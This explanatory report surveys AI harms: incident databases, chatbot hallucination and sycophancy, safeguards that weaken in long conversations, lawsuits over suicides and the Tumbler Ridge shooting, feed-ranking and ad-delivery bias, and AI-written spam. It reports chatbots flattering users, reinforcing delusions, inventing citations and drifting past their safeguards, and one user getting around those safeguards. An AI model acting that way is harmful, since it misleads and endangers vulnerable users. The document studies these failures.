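Not all of the 499 incidents involve confirmed harm. When reports left it unclear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers labelled the incident as though the worst plausible outcome had occurred. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. It was unclear whether that was the wrong decision, so the researchers assumed it was.

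### The OECD's monitor and harm to children

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't done so. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gets news articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then writes the summaries and assigns the labels.

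This monitor could help answer the question because it labels AI systems by task, separating chatbots, recommenders, content generation and object recognition. The main published analysis, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, instead groups reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

The 17 entries at the top of the monitor's list in mid-September 2026 give some idea of what a tally by task would contain. Six had the label for content generation, three for chatbots, three for recognition and one for recommenders. Four had no task label, and some had more than one. Seventeen entries are far too few for a ranking, but they reveal a problem with the chatbot label, since none of the three concerned a conversation that had harmed its user:

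- One covered a study warning that people could become too dependent on language models.
- Another covered worries about a new Meta agent that books flights and makes purchases.
- In the third, researchers demonstrated that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots.

Eight of the 17 entries were hazards, including a UN official's call for regulation. Counting all the monitor's chatbot entries would therefore mix harm with public debate about chatbots.

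*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the OECD monitor more selectively. It collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 had plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it, and left out pure speculation. The monitor supplied 1,143 of these and the AI Incident Database only 47, so this count overlaps least with Paligo's.

The researchers labeled each incident by the one failure most directly involved, not by the type of system, so the study has no total for chatbots.

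| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use that broke the norms of its setting, such as age-appropriateness | 398 | 30% |
| Malicious use | 228 | 17% |
| Failure to follow rules or regulations | 227 | 17% |
| Overreliance, or misleadingly human-like design | 146 | 11% |
| Unreliable performance | 128 | 10% |
| Hallucination | 47 | 4% |

(Other failures, including leaks of private data, make up the remaining 12%.)

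The category closest to companion chatbots is overreliance or human-like design, with 146 incidents. This is not a total for chatbots, because other chatbot cases appear elsewhere in the table. For example, the researchers put My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, in the first row because it had discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation of children make up 447 incidents, a third of the total, but these too are spread across several kinds of failure.

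The boundaries between these failures are also uncertain. The two labellers had an agreement score of 0.67 on a sample of 150 incidents, which by the usual convention supports only tentative conclusions. They disagreed most about similar categories, such as breaking the norms of a setting and breaking a rule.

### Three meanings of "source"

These studies differ partly because "source" can mean a system that fails, a person who misuses a system, or a product that causes harm while working as designed. Chatbots can be a source in all three senses. Westlaw's legal assistant CoCounsel reportedly invented quotations, which is a failure. An attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to help plan a stabbing at a Finnish school, which is misuse. One user reportedly spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grieved each time the conversation reset, although the software was working more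 or less normally.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown's CSET, divides the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms. These fit the three meanings fairly well.

| Meaning of "source" | CSET's mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A system fails | AI failure; failure of human oversight | A false facial recognition match; reviewers who accept a faulty system's results |
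| A person misuses a system | Misuse; attack on an AI system | Criminals who write malware with ChatGPT; a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safeguards |
| A product harms as designed | Harm by design; integration harm | An app for making fake nude images; scheduling software that gives workers unpredictable hours |

The last two mechanisms differ in intent. In harm by design, the developer means the system to do something harmful, whereas integration harm is unintended and results from where or how an organisation uses a system that works properly. The scheduling software is a real case from Starbucks, which wanted to match staffing to expected customer numbers.

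Failures of human oversight involve people as well as software. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people taking English tests in place of UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have been a warning that it was faulty. The company's reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.

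Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 AI Incident Database records. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 records. Most incidents were unintentional. Another 48 records involved either misuse or harm by design, but outsiders could not tell which because they didn't know what AI system someone had used. This problem is common, as Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

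MIT also found that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people rather than AI systems, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Both these findings and Hoffmann's can be right, because Hoffmann sampled from the whole database, including years when failures were more prominent. The falling share also doesn't mean that systems failed less often, since the number of reports grew quickly and reports of malicious use grew fastest.

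Researchers can also assign the same kind of event to different sources. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudify" app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues classify this as malicious use, which makes the students the source. Hoffmann treats such apps as harm by design, which makes the developer a source too. Both approaches are defensible, but a table of misuse cases would include this one under the first and might leave it out under the second.

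Which technology is the largest source of harm depends on what "source" means. If it means a system that failed, text generators are arguably ahead of robots and self-driving cars in recent records, with about 27 faulty documents against at most 19 incidents involving such machines. If it means a person misusing a system, tools for making images, voices and video are clearly ahead.

None of these counts is a good measure of harm from products that work as designed. Hoffmann suspects that the news underreports integration harm because it is less spectacular, and MIT's severity scale leaves out harm that builds up over many events. This gap probably affects recommendation systems the most. Atherton's roundups have no group for them, and only one of the 17 entries from the OECD involves them. That entry is about Iowa's plans for $126 million from a settlement with Meta over features that allegedly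 harmed children's mental health, and it counts as one incident regardless of how many children the features affected.

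## How do chatbots cause harm?

Chatbots can present false information as fact and agree with users whose beliefs or moods have become dangerous. Their safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and the companies that run them may fail to warn anyone about a user who seems likely to hurt someone. Courts have confirmed cases of harm from false information. Families have also alleged that chatbots caused suicides and killings, which is still in dispute, although experiments support parts of their claims.

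### False information presented as fact

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a large language model.

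Most current chatbots use a language model, which writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Nothing in this procedure checks the result against a record of facts. A citation to an invented court case has the same form as a citation to a real one (two surnames, a volume number, a court and a year), so a model can write either equally fluently.

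Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training doesn't remove these errors. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

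Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 75% confident, and deducting three points for each error. A guess with a 50% chance of being right would then lose one point on average, so the model would score higher by abstaining.

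OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions:

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Some of the best-documented cases involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. Atherton lists later cases in which a federal appeals court sanctioned lawyers over alleged fake citations and a draft national AI policy in South Africa reportedly contained invented references.

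The Deloitte report to the Australian government had similar faults, including made-up citations and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the citations. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the report's findings and recommendations stood.

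Connecting a model to a library of real documents reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about US federal cases. In another study it cites, research tools from two major legal publishers, which search real documents, gave false answers to more than 17% of queries. Both studies tested older models, so today's rates are probably lower.

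False medical information can do more damage. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs.

Chatbots can contribute to medical harm even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.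 People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the reply. A test that gives a chatbot all the facts is therefore weak evidence of how safely the public can use it.

### Agreement that reinforces delusion or despair

Training can also make a chatbot too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the chatbot can score well by agreeing even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*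 that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

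Flattery also changes what people think about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who used the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

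These participants were discussing quarrels. Trying to make someone delusional in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers have simulated the user instead. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which a user's delusion develops over 12 messages, and ran each one on eight models. They scored each reply from 0, if it brought the user back towards reality, to 2, if it amplified the delusion. The average score was 0.91. The models suggested help or otherwise stepped in at only about a third of the points where they should have, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. The models did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or plan than when the user stated it openly. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 often went along with delusions, but it can't show how a real person would have responded.

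The allegations in court are much more serious. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both now recovering, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, says Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. In another case, Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced the delusions of a Florida user who later died by suicide.

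### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

A chatbot's safeguards are often strongest when a user sends a single, explicit message. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but their replies to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent.

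Chatbots are harder to keep safe in long conversations. Before each reply, the model processes the earlier conversation again, up to a limit. A safety instruction or a cautious early answer can become a small part of a long text in which the chatbot has been playing a friend or mentor, and the model is then most likely to continue in that role. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), giving the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

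Experiments on other subjects also find that models become less reliable over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Average performance was 39% lower when the tasks were given in pieces, mostly because the models became less consistent. They tended to make assumptions early and stick to them. The tasks were things like writing code, so the 39% does not measure how much safeguards weaken. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) is closer to the issue. It found that GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

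The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer.

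Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, from a book about Stoicism into dark philosophical discussions. They also allege that when he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, about a month before his death, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

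### Failure to act on a warning

Police say an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home on 10 February 2026, then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before taking her own life. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

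Why OpenAI didn't contact the police is in dispute. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI says reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

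The conversations would help settle whether that judgment was reasonable. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A 90-page complaint has since described some of them and alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter, but it includes only what one side chose to present.

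OpenAI faces a related suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had reviewed the shooter's account eight months before the attack.

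No published experiment seems to have measured how well companies decide which users to report to the police. The decision is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers report nine of those ten and wrongly report 5% of the others, the police receive about 509 names, of which about 500 are mistakes. A stricter threshold spares many innocent users but misses more attackers. To judge OpenAI's threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many they reported and what happened afterwards.

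### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the claims against OpenAI are still at an early stage.

| Who is suing | Where | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and families | San Francisco Superior Court | 33 suits coordinated before one judge |
| Nine US states | Their own state courts | Florida sued in June, eight others in October |
| People affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Federal court in California | 37 claims, plus the province's own suit |
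| Soelberg's estate | Federal court in California | In April, the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case |
| A woman suing over the Florida State University shooting | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |

The count of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The group began with twelve cases in February, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

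The states' eight October suits make a different main claim, that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. A claim about misleading statements probably doesn't require proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so the states could win without settling whether it did, which is the question that matters most to the families.

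The first major chatbot death case ended without a ruling on that question. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In January 2026, she agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled four other cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve them. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

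### Did chatbots cause these deaths?

The families have a reasonable case. They have conversation records that show what the chatbot wrote and when, and controlled experiments have produced the same kinds of reply. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Some of the people who died had no known history of mental illness. Habib's lawyers say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death, though that is their own summary.

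The main reply is that distressed people seek out chatbots. Someone who is already suicidal may talk to one at night because nobody else is available, and the conversation then becomes part of the record of a death that would have happened anyway. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide after using it even if it has no effect on their risk. But a person's earlier distress doesn't rule out that a chatbot contributed to their death. Under California law, something generally has to be a substantial factor in causing harm to count as a cause, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

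*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different combinations of text or voice and types of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

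Chatbots can also help people in distress. In a trial of the chatbot Therabot, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, significantly more than on the waiting list. Researchers had built Therabot for treatment, and staff monitored the conversations so they could step in. The result doesn't carry over to an unsupervised general chatbot, but it makes it hard to argue that such conversations are harmful in themselves.

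AI companies could provide better evidence. OpenAI tested its flattering 2025 update on a portion of its users before the full release. If such tests assign users to versions at random, the company could compare how often people with no earlier signs of distress began to express suicidal or delusional thoughts under each version. A higher rate under the more agreeable version would be strong evidence that the chatbot worsens people's mental health, because the two groups would otherwise be alike. Equal rates would favour the view that distressed people happened to be using it. Deaths are probably too rare for this comparison, so researchers would also need to compare the medical records and complete conversation histories of people who died with those of similar people who didn't.

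Chatbots plausibly contributed to some of these deaths, especially where the records show encouragement over weeks or months. Nobody has shown how many deaths would not have happened without them, or whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

### What companies changed, and whether it worked

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can notify parents if the system detects signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. That November, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for contacting the police, and that under the new rules it would have reported the shooter's account.

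The most detailed test of any of these changes is OpenAI's own. In October 2025, the company updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of replies that met its standards in deliberately difficult conversations:

| Subject | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
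| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI also reported that the updated model stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. These are large improvements, and some of them very likely carried over to ordinary use. But OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and used automated graders. Clinicians who judged replies separately agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The test also covered only what the chatbot wrote and didn't measure what happened to the people using it.

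Habib died about six months after this update. If his family's account is correct, the safeguards still failed in at least one long series of conversations, but one case isn't enough to tell whether failures have become less common.

No published study appears to have measured whether parental controls, age limits or the new rules on contacting the police have reduced self-harm or violence. News reports are little help in answering this. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries from three incident collections, and they caution that a report of a company's response doesn't establish that the company carried it out or that it worked.

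## How do recommendation systems, automated publishing and deepfakes cause harm?

A recommendation system chooses and orders what each user sees. It can show harmful material to more people, though it rarely creates that material, and it can keep someone watching for longer than is good for them. Automated publishing lets one person post as much as a large staff could, and deepfakes let a stranger imitate someone's face or voice. Randomised experiments have found that feed ranking has small effects on political attitudes. The losses from individual deepfake scams are obvious, but the total is hard to calculate.

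### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software collects roughly 1,500 posts, and a model estimates how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each of the most promising ones. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals generally appear nearer the top. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X lowered the weight for replies to 5 in the version it published in August 2026.

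Suppose the feed has to order two posts, a friend's holiday photo and an angry post about a local politician. The model gives the photo a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The angry post has only a 6% chance of a like, but a 3% chance of a reply because people want to argue with it. With a like worth 0.5, and ignoring other reactions, the totals depend on the weight for replies:

| Weight on replies | Holiday photo | Angry post |
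|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 |
| 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.03 + 0.405 = 0.435 |

The angry post moves to the top once the weight passes 3.5. People at the company can cause this without wanting angry posts there, just by deciding that replies (or comments, on other platforms) are worth more than likes, perhaps because they take more effort to write.

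Negative reactions can reverse the order again. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August 2026 code, describes a weight of minus 234 on the chance that the user will report a post. If this user had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting the angry post, the post would lose 0.117 points and drop to 0.063, well below the photo. The weights apply to predictions for one user, not to total likes and reports, so a popular reading of the code, that a single report cancels 468 likes, is wrong.

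A higher weight on replies doesn't always favour worse material. Li and Gao compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 46% of the engagement for posts linking to credible sources and 33% for posts linking to unreliable ones, so a higher reply weight could help credible sources. But when they rebuilt the algorithm and simulated the spread of posts, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. The formula adds the different kinds of predicted engagement together, so enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. A rule that held a post back unless the model also predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. Real users might respond differently from the simulated ones.

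Outsiders can check the formula more easily than the predictions that go into it. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025 from the finished feed back to its inputs. They found 13 places where the working code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's use of its language model Grok in ranking and moderation made inspection harder.

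Users also may not want the posts that score highly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan posts, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

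### How an advert can miss women without anyone asking

Platforms choose adverts in a similar way, but they also take into account how much the advertiser will pay. Suppose a timber company offers $10 for each click on a job advert and sets no limit by sex. The platform's model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, so showing the advert is worth an average of 20 cents for a man and 10 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 15 cents for either, the platform shows the job advert only to men. Real bids vary, so the audience is usually skewed towards men rather than entirely male.

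Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought job adverts aimed at identical audiences, changing only the job. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the adverts were 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and about 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

Advertising prices can also cause an advert to reach fewer women than men, even if women are just as interested. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) found that an advert for careers in science and technology reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so an advertiser trying to get the most views for its money reaches more men.

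This type of harm is unlikely to appear in a collection of news reports, because a woman who never sees a job advert doesn't know she missed it and can't complain about it. Researchers found the pattern by buying adverts and comparing who saw them.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The best evidence on feeds comes from experiments that randomly change what real users see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' help.

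| Experiment | Users | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks | Algorithm switched on: views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switched off: no detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Hostile political posts moved down or up for a week | Warmth towards the opposing party rose 2.11 or fell 2.48 points out of 100 |
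| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | Five alternative rankings, over six months | Gap in warmth between own party and the other fell 1.5 points out of 100 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.12 is a small shift.)

The difference between switching X's algorithm on and off helps explain why earlier experiments run with Meta found no detectable effect on polarization. During the 2020 US election, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and in other trials reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Some people took the results to mean that algorithms have no political influence.

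Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only among people who had previously used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also began following more conservative accounts. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and people kept following the accounts they had found through it after it was turned off. Removing an algorithm may therefore not undo its initial effects.

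This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a fairly small group. Only about 1,200 of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may differ from other users. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties or participants' life satisfaction.

Changing which political posts people see seems to affect that hostility more than switching the whole algorithm does. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed several attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Moving these posts down the feed also made people less angry and sad while they were using X, but their emotions did not differ significantly when the researchers asked again after the experiment.

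The longer trial by Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. Its rankings promoted constructive posts, replaced political posts with ones that both parties might value, or added news from reliable outlets. Over six months, their combined effect was to lower an index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The trial found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly, so the fall in hostility could be a chance result, although hostility fell under all five rankings. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its own rankings might have a larger effect.

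In the same trial, the new rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. On this evidence, a platform could probably make its feed a little less divisive without losing much business.

### The verdict against Meta and Google

Critics also blame feeds for harms other than political hostility. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to the platforms as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

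The jury concluded that Meta and YouTube were both negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

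Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, accepted this distinction between design and content when she refused a new trial on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Feed ranking does not fit neatly into either category, because the company designs the formula but the formula selects other people's posts.

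Meta called the plaintiff's theory an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, and said it expected to win on appeal. YouTube had argued throughout the five-week trial that it is a video service, not a social media platform. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026).

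The verdict is evidence about one person. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and the companies' negligence didn't have to be the only cause of the harm. The jury didn't have to separate the effect of ranking from that of autoplay or any other feature, or estimate how many other children the platforms have harmed, so the verdict won't answer those questions even if it survives the appeals. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and some could turn out differently because the plaintiffs' histories differ.

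The experiments don't contradict the verdict, even though two found no effect on wellbeing. Piccardi and Stray recruited only adults, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed made one user in 100 worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect the other 99, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which a trial of several thousand people would almost certainly miss. Finding out whether feeds cause this kind of harm would take a long trial of different designs among teenagers who already use these platforms heavily, and the companies are in the best position to run one.

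Some of the designs have already changed. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of nearly all the states.

### What one operator can publish

Ranking systems work with whatever people post, and language models have made posting much easier. AkiraBot was a program that used an OpenAI model to send spam through the chat boxes and contact forms on websites. The security company SentinelOne reported in 2025 that AkiraBot had reached at least 80,000 sites, offering dubious services to improve their search rankings. The model wrote a different message for each site, mentioning what the business did, so filters that look for repeated text were less likely to catch the spam.

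Cheap machine-written text makes spam profitable at response rates that were once too low to be worthwhile. If a person needed three minutes to write each message, 80,000 messages would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A small language model could write them all for less than $100 at 2024 prices. If one recipient in 10,000 then paid $500, the eight sales would bring in $4,000, which is $1 an hour for a human writer but a very good return for someone running a bot.

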